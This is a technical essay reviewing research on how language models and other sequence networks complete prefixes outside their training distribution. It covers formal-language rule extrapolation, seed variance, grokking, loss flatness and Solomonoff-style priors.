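A network that hasn't learned R1 can't extrapolate it, so the Transformer's scores on these languages are weak evidence about rule extrapolation. Mészáros and colleagues tried different numbers of layers and attention heads, but larger Transformers did not do meaningfully better. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier research had shown such weaknesses mostly through OOD failures. They instead study in-distribution learning, comparing how much training data Transformers and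 recurrent networks need to learn to track a changing state.

A network can fail on legal prompts and still have almost the same loss as one that succeeds. In these languages, parity matters only for deciding when a string may end, and each string ends once. A model that ignores parity has to spread the probability of ending over odd and even counts alike, so it gives the actual ending about half the probability it should. This adds about 1 bit to the loss for each string, or about 0.003 nats per position when averaged over 257 positions. On the first regular language, the losses of the LSTM, Mamba and the Transformer vary by 0.005 to 0.007 from run to run, so a complete failure to track parity could easily go unnoticed in the loss.

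### Runs that may never have ended

Failure to learn parity may not fully explain the Transformer's score of 0.067 on b^n a^2m. Guessing parity at random would give about 0.5, so a network with only that problem should have scored much higher.

Legal prompts for this language already obey R2, so a model that stops at once scores 1 on that rule. The Transformer averaged 0.182, with a standard deviation of 0.405. Eleven runs would give these figures, to three decimal places, if two scored 1 and nine scored 0. Mészáros and colleagues report statistics over five seeds but say that they ran more in some cases.

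The evaluation scores only completions that reach an end-of-sequence token within the length limit. To score 0 on R2, a run would have to write a b after an a in every scored completion, which would be strange for a network with a loss of 0.039 when the best networks reach 0.037. It seems more likely that the nine runs never ended their completions, so there was nothing to score.

Even a perfect model could fail to end its strings, because the main results use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. When the number of a's is even, a legal string of b^n a^2m may stop or continue. If continuing is always more probable, greedy decoding never stops, however well the model has learned parity. If this happened, the score of 0.067 partly measures how the networks and the scoring handled long strings.

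### How the scoring affects the ranking

Excluding unfinished completions makes sense when a network would have finished correctly with more room, but it can also hide errors. For example, a network could correctly add b's to the OOD prompts of a^n b^n that need them, stop on the balanced ones, and write b's forever on the 93 prompts that need a's. It would obey R1 on 158 of 251 prompts, but excluding the unfinished completions would raise its score to 158 of 158, or 100%.

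Greedy completions can be very long even on a^n b^n. After "aaaaaaaa", a perfect model of the 128 training strings gives another a probability 120/121. Greedy decoding therefore keeps writing a's until there are at least 127, and the network then has to match them with b's. A network that treats an OOD prompt such as "abaaaaaa" the same way can fail R1 by slightly miscounting at that length, even though it is following the rule.

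Counting errors of this kind do occur on legal strings. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) tests an earlier network that was meta-trained, meaning it was trained on many small learning tasks so that it would learn new ones quickly. On a^n b^n, the network predicted the end of the string too early, and the error grew with n. Training on more data than the original experiments used did not remove the problem.

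Mészáros and colleagues also report the largest R1 accuracy from each run, rather than the accuracy at the end of training. They do this because small variations in the loss can go with large changes in OOD behaviour, but picking the maximum favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates. If a run's accuracy varied around 45% with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the best of 100 independent measurements would typically be about 65%.

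This may help explain why the Transformer scored 65.7% on a^n b^n here but only 43.7% in the experiments by Reizinger and colleagues, although the number of layers also changed from five to seven. This 22-point gap is as large as the one between the Transformer and the xLSTM in the later paper. The lowest loss and the highest accuracy may also come from different points in a run, so the two figures in a table cell may not describe the same weights.

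The ranking itself changes if we sample each token at random according to its probability instead of taking the most probable one. Mészáros and colleagues compared all the architectures except the xLSTM on five languages in this way, and found that the LSTM then appeared to do best. To see how this can happen, consider two hypothetical networks that need five correct tokens to finish a string:

| | Network A | Network B |
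|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the most probable tokens are all correct | 65% | 45% |
| Probability of each correct token | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Chance of sampling all five correctly | 59% | 95% |
| R1 accuracy with greedy decoding | 65% | 45% |
| R1 accuracy with sampling, ignoring lucky draws | 38% | 43% |

Network A is right more often, but network B is more confident when it is right. Both methods are valid, but greedy decoding tests whether the network ranks the right token first, while sampling tests how much probability it gives to completions that obey the rule. A claim that Transformers extrapolate best on a^n b^n therefore needs to specify that it refers to greedy decoding.

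### A few runs on a few strings

With five runs per architecture, some gaps are also statistically uncertain. On a^n b^n, the Transformer's lead of 22 percentage points over the xLSTM is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Its lead over Mamba is much more convincing, at nearly five times the standard error, although the problems with the scoring still apply. Mészáros and colleagues also tried three learning rates and two optimisation algorithms. With the best settings for each architecture, the LSTM still did best on the regular languages and the Transformer on the others.

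Mean accuracy can also be misleading when few networks score near it. On the first regular language, the Transformer's mean OOD accuracy was 0.445, with a standard deviation of 0.461. Since accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, a spread that wide means most runs scored near one end or the other. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar split among Transformers trained on balanced brackets. All were accurate in-distribution, but on the OOD test one group got almost every answer wrong and another had high accuracy. In such cases, the share of runs that learn a rule is more informative than the mean.

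The training sets were also tiny. They contained every string up to the length limit, which is only 128 strings for a^n b^n and 85 for a^n b^n c^n. Any test string within that limit is therefore also a training string, so a low test loss on these languages can't distinguish a network that has learned to count from one that has memorised the strings. The OOD prompts are a better test, because a network can't have memorised how to complete them. For b^n a^2m, however, there are at most eight different OOD prompts. The researchers made them by putting an a in front of eight-letter strings that consist of at least one b followed by a's, and only eight such strings exist.

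### How people completed the same kinds of prompt

Mészáros and colleagues gave 14 people an online questionnaire as a rough comparison. For each of two languages, participants saw three complete strings and then continued some unfinished ones as they saw fit. They could leave the answer blank if they thought a string was already complete.

| Language | People, R1 | People, R2 on the completion | Best network, R1 |
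|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any a's and b's | 65.4% | 60.5% | 86.2% (LSTM) |
| a^n b^n | 41.5% | 62.3% | 65.7% (Transformer) |

The researchers present the pilot only as a source of intuition, and it may not be reliable even for that. For the first language, the prompts were "aba", "abba", "abaaba", "abab" and "aaba". All but the last already contain an even number of a's, so someone who left every answer blank would have scored 80% on R1, more than the participants did. The prompts for a^n b^n included "baa", "abaa", "bba" and "baab", which are much shorter than the networks' prompts.

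The participants also had far less evidence about the rules. Their examples for the first language were "baba", "baa" and "babbaaa". All three have an even number of a's, but they also start with "ba" and end in "a". Nobody told the participants which pattern mattered, so an answer that broke R1 may have followed another pattern that fitted the examples as well.

### Extensions to mixtures of sources

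In 2025 the same group extended the work to training data that mix several sources. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* compares small Transformers with the Bayesian predictor, which infers the source of the prompt. When no source fits a prompt well, this predictor can still assign nearly all the probability to the one that fits best. If each token is 10% more probable under one source than under another, a prompt of 100 tokens multiplies the odds in favour of the first by nearly 14,000. The Transformers' predictions were less likely to follow a single source, which may be an advantage when none is right.

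Bayes' rule leaves the posterior undefined when every source gives the prompt probability zero. The Transformers could still generalise compositionally in such cases, so the researchers conclude that Bayesian inference from the training data alone can't explain all of the networks' rational-looking behaviour.

*Transcending Bayesian Inference* reports very similar experiments and suggests that Transformers learn general algorithms rather than only fitting the mixture. The results on a^n b^n are compatible with this idea, but the algorithm need not be the one a person would write down for R1, since none of the 20 ordinary Transformers that Reizinger and colleagues trained reliably added whichever letter was missing.

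## How training history changes the completion

Reizinger and colleagues trained 20 ordinary Transformers on a^n b^n, varying only the random seed, and the models' R1 accuracy on out-of-distribution prompts ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%. The mix of training data, the length of training and the scaling of the parameters can also change how a network behaves outside the training distribution, often with almost no effect on how it handles ordinary text.

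### One hundred runs of the same training

BERT is a Transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same trained copy 100 separate times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

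On new MNLI pairs, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on pairs in which a shallow cue is misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. A network that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets every such pair wrong, while random guessing would score 50%.

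| Type of pair | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The seed made a large difference to the first two types but almost none to the third, where all 100 networks followed the misleading cue. So low variation across seeds is not evidence that a network has learned the right rule.

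This version of BERT labels sentence pairs rather than completing prefixes. The test sentences are also possible English, so they are more like the improbable prefixes discussed earlier than like "aba". But the result has the same cause. MNLI accuracy depends so little on these pairs that networks can label them very differently from one another and still score about 84%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Underspecification depends on the whole procedure, including the architecture and the training algorithm, whereas the related idea of non-identifiability concerns only what the data determine. So the data may leave a completion open even if every run of a particular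 procedure produces the same one.

Choosing the run that scores best on a validation set doesn't help much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task. The 15% of runs with the highest validation scores scored only 0.09% above average on the test set, even though both sets came from the same distribution. For the larger version, whose fine-tuning was less stable, validation scores predicted test scores better.

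### Questions that two rules can explain

MNLI consists of real sentences, so researchers can't easily control which rules it supports. The question-formation task gives them that control. A network reads a statement and turns it into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. It could follow either of two rules:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the statement.
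- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, as English does.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

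All the training questions are like the first row, so both rules fit them perfectly. The test questions are like the second row. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on the test, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

The training data can also contain statements that the network only has to copy, with a marker to distinguish them from the questions. These may include a statement like the one in the second row. The network may therefore have seen both the statement and the question marker, but never one after the other, so together they form a prefix with probability zero.

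### How copied sentences affect questions

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) varied the copied statements but kept the training questions the same. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is centre-embedded, because a clause interrupts the main one. In a right-branching sentence, such as the one about the dogs, the extra clause comes at the end. Qin and colleagues trained six-layer Transformers from 50 random seeds on each dataset, and every network reached 100% on in-distribution questions.

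All 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule when they had only right-branching statements to copy, or none. Networks that copied only centre-embedded statements strongly favoured the rule. In every case, the training questions fitted the hierarchical rule and the alternative equally well, so the copied statements must have caused the difference.

Qin and colleagues explain this by what it takes to predict the statements themselves. In a right-branching sentence, the verb usually comes straight after its subject, so the previous word is enough to predict the verb's form. In a centre-embedded sentence, another clause separates the subject from its verb, and the network predicts better if it keeps track of which verb belongs to which subject. It can then use the same information to find the main auxiliary when it forms a question. On this account, learning to fit prefixes that the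 training data allow changes how the network completes a prefix that they rule out.

The variety of the data matters as well. Qin and colleagues counted the different grammatical structures among the copied centre-embedded statements, ignoring the choice of words:

- With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen.
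- With 5 to 20, test accuracy swung up and down during training.
- With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

Variety sometimes favoured the wrong rule. When 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, more variety in the remaining 1% led the networks to settle on the linear rule.

To measure the swings, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change from one test to the next. A network whose score rose steadily from 0% to 100% over 300,000 steps would average less than one percentage point, while one that alternated between 20% and 80% would average 60 points. When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, all the stable runs ended near 0% or 100%. The unstable ones could end anywhere in between, so their final score depended partly on when training stopped.

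### Training after the loss has levelled off

Stopping training early can make a network seem much worse at generalising than it would eventually become. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers on question formation for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds for each of five depths. At the best depth, accuracy on in-distribution questions levelled off early, when average accuracy on out-of-distribution questions was still below 40%. By the end of training, out-of-distribution accuracy had risen to nearly 90%.

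Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after "grokking", in which test accuracy improves long after a network has fitted its training data. Earlier studies had stopped training at the plateau, reported OOD accuracies below 20% and concluded that ordinary Transformers fail at the task. Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between the two kinds of copied statement. When the data contained only one kind, their networks learned one of the rules without a gradual transition.

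The score on question formation covers only the first word of the question. In the unicorn example, a network that wrote "Does my unicorn who sing move?" would get full marks despite dropping the wrong auxiliary. A network that chose between the two auxiliaries at random would score about 50%. The improvement is good evidence that the networks learned to choose the right auxiliary, but weaker evidence that they completed the whole question correctly.

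Medium-depth networks did best, and very shallow and very deep ones rarely succeeded. Murty and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy eventually passed 80%. Given the swings that Qin and colleagues found, this measure could include runs that passed 80% and later fell back.

They also looked for an internal property that predicts which depth does best. Weight size and the narrowness of the attention patterns increased in all the networks, so neither was useful. A better predictor was how closely a tree-structured computation could reproduce the network's internal results. But the trees that best matched the networks were close to the correct grammar even in networks that failed the test, so a network can represent grammatical structure without using it to form questions.

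Early stopping has a similar effect on COGS, a benchmark that trains networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas and tests them on new combinations of familiar parts. The original study stopped training when in-distribution validation performance stopped improving, and its Transformer scored 35% on the test. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) turned off early stopping in the original code and got 65%. With its own settings and a fixed 50,000 steps, it reached 81%. Once in-distribution accuracy is 100%, it can't distinguish a checkpoint that scores 35% on the test from one that scores 81%.

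Even the loss on OOD examples can be misleading. Csordás and colleagues found that loss and accuracy could rise together on such examples. Suppose each question has two possible answers. At first a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half, so its accuracy is 50% and its average loss is 1.03 bits. Later it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 80% of the questions and 0.001 on the rest. Its accuracy is now 80%, but its loss has risen to 2.0 bits because it gives the right answer so little probability on the questions it gets wrong.

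However, longer training does not always help. On a task with longer sequences of list operations than those in training, Csordás and colleagues saw the accuracy of some Transformers drop to zero and never recover.

### Why the network keeps changing

When a network reaches the minimum loss, the average gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the parameters) is zero. But each training step uses only a small batch of texts. After "aa" in the coin-tossing version of a^n b^n, a perfect network gives a and b equal probability. If one batch contains more a's than b's at that point, that step raises the probability of a, and a later batch reverses this. The parameters therefore keep moving around the set of values with minimal loss, which can change how the network completes impossible prefixes.

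Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, prove that under certain conditions this movement drifts towards flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. Their proof covers stochastic gradient descent, the simplest method of training on batches, with very small steps. The noise in its updates is strongest in directions where the loss curves steeply, so it is harder to stay in steep regions. Their experiments use AdamW, a more elaborate algorithm that the proof doesn't cover, but the networks still moved to flatter regions after the loss had levelled off.

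One of Liu and colleagues' examples is very close to R1. The training strings contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in any order, and the network has to predict one hidden bracket from the others. It can count the visible brackets and predict whichever kind is one short. It can also combine many random features that happen to give the right answer on the training strings. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution in a one-layer Transformer works by counting.

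They then replace the output layer and fit the new one to n random strings, most of which break the rule of equal numbers. The new layer has to calculate the difference between the counts of the two kinds of bracket. With the flattest solution, it gives the right difference for every string with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), which is 99.9% for n = 10. A preference that isn't part of the loss could therefore lead a network to a general counting rule. The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches the flattest solution, and the new output layer needs examples that break the rule of equal numbers.

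### The same loss from different networks

Liu and colleagues also compared trained networks with almost the same loss. They generated text from a random grammar, so they knew the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained Transformers to fill in masked tokens, then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on their internal features to identify a hidden grammatical symbol behind a stretch of text. The adversarial training in the table added an objective meant to make the features less useful without raising the loss, much as the adversarial training on a^n b^n aimed to break R1.

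| Source of the features | Loss | 32-token stretch | 16-token stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true probabilities of the hidden tokens | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row is the most surprising. A predictor with the lowest possible loss, whose only features are the correct probabilities, is less useful to the classifier than an ordinary Transformer. The Transformer's features therefore contain useful information that is missing from its predictions.

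Larger networks also had better features at the same loss. Their greater capacity does not fully explain this, because a large Transformer can contain a small one. We can copy the small network's weights into the large one and repeat them or fill the remaining places with zeros, with some adjustments for the normalisation layers. The large network then makes the same predictions, with the same loss and equally poor features. Training could have produced this version of the large network, but it produced one with better features. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm is more likely to reach some minimum-loss solutions than others.

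The researchers think the flatness of the loss surface explains the preference. On a third task, the ordinary network scored 55.7%, while the adversarial network, whose loss surface was more than twice as curved, scored 50.2%. Among networks of different sizes with nearly the same loss, those with flatter minima also scored higher.

Flatness alone can't determine how a network behaves, though. A tiny network that computes u × max(0, v × x) gives the same output for every x with u = 1 and v = 1 as it does with u = 10 and v = 0.1. But if we train it with squared error on the input x = 1, the total curvature of the loss at the minimum is about 50 times as large for the second version.

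These experiments are only indirect evidence about completions. The networks fill in blanks using the text on both sides instead of continuing prefixes, and Liu and colleagues tested most of them on text from the training distribution. They also compared ordinary training with deliberately sabotaged training, rather than comparing two standard optimisers. The experiments do show that networks with the same architecture and nearly the same loss can differ internally in ways that affect how they do on later tasks.

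Csordás and colleagues give more direct evidence that the parametrisation affects generalisation. Designers can scale a token's embedding or its position information before the network adds the two. On COGS, networks reached 100% in-distribution accuracy with either kind of scaling or with none. On the generalisation test, they scored 78% with enlarged token embeddings, 80% with shrunken position information and 62% without scaling. A network can largely undo such scaling by learning larger or smaller embeddings, so the gap probably arises from the path that training takes.

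### Smooth variation or two clusters

The scores of different seeds can vary smoothly around an average or, as with the Transformers trained on balanced brackets, fall into two clusters. The BERT networks fit neither pattern neatly. Over all the misleading pairs with shared words in a different order, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. If every network had scored at one end of the range or the other, the standard deviation would have been about 25 points, so many must have scored in between. But *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the better and worse networks in separate basins of the loss surface. The networks seem to have learned two kinds of solution, each applied with varying consistency.

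Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found clearer clusters on question formation, using 80 seeds per setting. When 10% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, some networks scored 0% and others 80% to 100%. At 90%, three-layer networks formed one cluster around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks therefore applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they applied still varied with the seed.

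Clusters are easy to miss in a small study. If 80% of runs learn a rule perfectly and the rest fail completely, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all succeed. A researcher would then conclude that the training procedure reliably teaches the rule.

Zhao and colleagues argue that clusters can also explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. They trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped abruptly from low to high, but the share of runs reaching at least 20% accuracy rose more gradually. Someone who trained only one network of each size could mistake this gradual change in the odds for a sharp threshold. There was also a real minimum size, since networks with only one layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were, even though they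 were perfectly accurate on the lengths used in training.

Training a large language model 80 times from scratch would be extremely expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They tested the models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on which random guessing gets 25% right.

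| Share of multiple-choice data | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | most near 0%, because they didn't answer in the required format |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, the other at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | all around 25% or more |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or more with 10% of such data. The smaller model's two clusters also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, so they did not result just from counting answers as right or wrong. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. However, the experiment mainly shows whether a model relearns an answer format, and resetting two layers may not have the same effect as training from scratch.

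Some clusters may form because training stops when only some of the networks have learned a skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In each run that learned it, the probability of the correct next number stayed very low for a long time and then jumped, at a different time for each seed. All ten runs learned the task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did.

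The jump happened at the same time as the attention patterns needed for copying appeared. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the same model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model mainly lacked these patterns. If one run stopped before the jump and another after it, they could complete the same unfamiliar prefix quite differently. More training would remove that difference once both had learned to copy, but it would not necessarily change a network that has settled on the linear rule for questions.

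### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it, which changes which prefixes count towards the training objective. A prefix that was impossible in the original training text, such as a request followed by a special response marker, may become very common during instruction tuning.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own completions, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The prefixes now come partly from the model, so the objective can include prefixes that the original distribution p could never produce. If a model trained on a^n b^n begins one string in 1,000 with "aba", it will complete that prefix about 100 times in 100,000 samples.

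What the model learns from those samples depends on the reward. If the reward is 1 for equal numbers of a's and b's and 0 otherwise, adding one b to "aba" and stopping gets a higher reward than stopping at once, so the model can learn to preserve R1. But if the reward is for strings in the language, every completion of "aba" gets 0. The model can then learn to avoid writing "aba", but the reward doesn't favour any completion over another when a user supplies that prefix.

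Further training can also change how models complete prefixes that appear in neither training stage. Instruction tuning on ordinary tokens made Zheng and colleagues' models much better at answering requests split into single characters. Similarly, training on copied statements changed how networks formed questions.

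## Whether there is a correct completion

Networks with nearly the same training loss complete "aba" in different ways, so the loss is no reason to prefer one completion over another. Mészáros and colleagues therefore ask what an ideal predictor should do when the training data leave the answer open. They studied rule extrapolation because it seemed rational, or at least desirable, but acknowledge that they had no principled reason for calling it rational.

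### A question about Bob's model

They begin with a story in which Bob uses an autoregressive language model to generate a large collection of texts. His enemy Charlie alters a text from the same model into one the model could never have produced. Charlie then asks Alice, who has seen Bob's texts, to predict how Bob's model will complete the altered text.

Alice's question has a correct answer, because Bob's model has next-token probabilities for every prefix, including Charlie's. The answer is hard for her to find because many other lists of next-token probabilities would have generated the same texts.

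Some sources of text have no such answer. Suppose Bob, who has no model, tosses a coin until it lands tails, counts the tosses, and writes that many a's followed by the same number of b's. This produces exactly the coin-tossing distribution on a^n b^n. But Bob's procedure never chooses a token based on a prefix, so there is no fact about how it would continue "aba".

### Solomonoff's prior

To choose between the lists, Alice needs a prior, meaning a set of probabilities that she gives them before she sees any text. Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general prior in the 1960s. It uses a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. We toss a coin repeatedly and feed the results to the machine as its program. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), which gives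 the formula in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025):

M(x) = sum of 2^(−program length) over all programs whose output begins with x

Suppose the machine has written 0101 and only two programs could have produced this. One has 5 bits and alternates 0 and 1 forever. The other has 8 bits and writes 0101 followed by 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. The longer program still affects the prediction until the data contradict it.

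We can also describe this prior as a weighted mixture of predictors. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows why such a mixture predicts well. If a predictor has weight 2^(−10), the mixture's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence. If a computable process generates the data, the mixture's predictions also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

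No computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever without producing more output and no general procedure identifies them all. Hilary Putnam had already shown that no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. Given any such predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Mészáros and colleagues accept this limitation and offer their version as a guide for building and judging practical models.

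### A mixture over lists

Solomonoff's prior gives every finite string a positive probability, so no prompt is impossible under it. But it predicts how a single sequence continues, so to apply it here we would have to join the training strings and the prompt into one sequence, and the prompt would then count as evidence about the source. After a million members of a^n b^n, a string that starts with "aba" would suggest that the source sometimes makes mistakes. In the story, however, Charlie altered the text, so the prompt is not evidence about Bob's model.

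Mészáros and colleagues make two changes. They separate the training data from the prompt, and they mix over lists of next-token probabilities instead of distributions over whole strings, because several lists can share one such distribution. Let q_i be the i-th list and K_i the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Alice's prediction is

P(token | prompt, data) = sum over i of w_i × q_i(token | prompt)

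where the weights come from Bayes' rule:

w_i = 2^(−K_i) × q_i(data) / [ sum over j of 2^(−K_j) × q_j(data) ]

The denominator is the probability that the whole mixture gives to the training data. Mészáros and colleagues instead print p_data, the probability under Bob's model. This looks like a slip, since their own statement of Solomonoff's method uses the mixture there. With p_data, a list that agrees with Bob's model on every possible string would keep its prior weight. If all such lists together started with a weight of 0.001, Alice's probabilities would add up to 0.001 instead of 1 once the data had eliminated the rest. The substitution doesn't affect comparisons between lists, because the denominator cancels.

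### Odds that no data can change

For two lists A and B, Bayes' rule gives

odds of A against B = 2^(K_B − K_A) × q_A(data) / q_B(data)

If the lists agree on everything that the training distribution can produce, the last ratio is always 1. A ten-bit difference in program length then gives odds of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the shorter program, and more data doesn't change those odds. The table compares this with an ordinary case, in which the longer program gives each training string 1% more probability.

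| Training strings | Odds for the shorter program if the longer one predicts 1% better | Odds if both predict the strings equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 100 | 379 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 700 | about even | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 20 | 1,024 to 1 |

The total counter completes "aba" by adding one b, while the stopper ends the string at once. If these were the only candidates, Alice would give b a probability of 99.9% if the total counter's program were ten bits shorter than the stopper's, and 0.1% if it were ten bits longer. With more candidates, the probability depends on the total weight of all the lists that continue with b.

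Mészáros and colleagues recognise that their predictor, unlike Solomonoff's, depends on the prior even with unlimited data, and they conclude that the prior must favour simple explanations. But the theorems about Solomonoff's method don't support that choice. Sterkenburg points out that the method is reliable because it gives every computable source some positive weight, and he doubts that the preference for short programs makes it more reliable. After an impossible prompt, giving every list some weight isn't enough to determine the answer, so the answer depends entirely on the preference for short programs.

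### Which machine?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of ordinary code depends on the programming language. Suppose that on machine U the total counter needs 40 bits and the stopper needs 50. Another machine, V, runs the stopper whenever its program begins with 1. If the program begins with 0, V drops the 0 and runs the rest as U would. V is still universal, but on V the stopper needs 1 bit and the total counter needs 41. The odds change from 1,024 to 1 in favour of the total counter on U to about a trillion to 1 against it on V.

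*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes the same point about ordinary prediction by comparing "natural" and "gruesome" machines. A string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones on a natural machine, but more complex on a gruesome one. Solomonoff prediction with a gruesome machine may therefore predict a one after a few zeros.

More training text need not remove such differences when the prompt is impossible. Machines U and V can make the same predictions about everything after "aab" and still make different ones about "aba", however much text arrives. The usual defence is that the differences disappear as data accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, but Sterkenburg shows that for some sequences the predictions from two machines never converge.

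AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose its actions, can also lack the observations needed to correct its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that the agent may never explore enough to correct a bad prior, so the bias can last indefinitely.

Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over universal machines and proves that a prior that includes all of them gives a result in the same class of priors as Solomonoff induction on one machine. We still have to choose each machine's weight, and for "aba" that choice can decide the answer.

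### What could settle the matter

Alice's best reply is that she knows more than what is in Bob's texts. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the data, so that the sequence is never short. If Alice has watched many similar models complete illegal strings, and most balanced the letters, she has evidence about Bob's model. With enough such evidence, the choice of machine would hardly matter, but the evidence would come from other models rather than from Bob's texts.

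She can also reply that ordinary programming languages agree about many cases. Suppose a list matches the total counter except after one arbitrary 20-letter prompt, where it has seventeen a's. In most languages, the program for this list has to specify that prompt, which takes about 20 extra bits and reduces the program's weight by a factor of about a million. A preference for short programs is therefore a good reason to ignore arbitrary exceptions. It helps much less in choosing between two short rules, such as balancing the letters and stopping.

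Sterkenburg observes that independent reasons to prefer a particular machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

The problem resembles one that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past answers fit addition, but also "quaddition", which gives the same results for those numbers and 5 for everything else. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this to language models and concludes that we shouldn't expect a finite set of examples to teach a model a rule. It reports that models are nearly perfect at addition within the training range but their accuracy collapses beyond it, whereas a system that followed the rule should get worse only gradually, as it ran into limits such as memory.

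We can still call the model wrong about addition, because people agree on what addition requires for large numbers. There is no such agreement about how to complete "aba", so the correct completion depends on what the user wants. Adding one b is correct if the user asked for a string with equal numbers of a's and b's, while stopping is correct if the user wants the model to stop once a string has become illegal.

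### Is obeying R1 the shorter program?

Mészáros and colleagues expect simple explanations to lead to rule extrapolation, but they don't compare the simplicity of R1 (equal numbers of a's and b's) with that of a rule that stops once R2 (no a after a b) is broken. We can compare them roughly by writing each as a program, meaning a set of instructions. In the table, a program stops when none of its instructions applies.

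| Instruction | Total counter | Stopper | Full R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with an a, then write a or b with equal probability until there is a b | yes | yes | yes |
| After that, write b while a's outnumber b's | yes | yes | yes |
| If an a has followed a b, stop at once | no | yes | no |
| If b's outnumber a's, write a | no | no | yes |

Here the total counter is the shortest program because its own strings obey R2 automatically, so it never has to check R2. A preference for short programs therefore favours "abab" over stopping, which supports Mészáros and colleagues. But this preference doesn't favour R1 in full, because the total counter never adds a missing "a".

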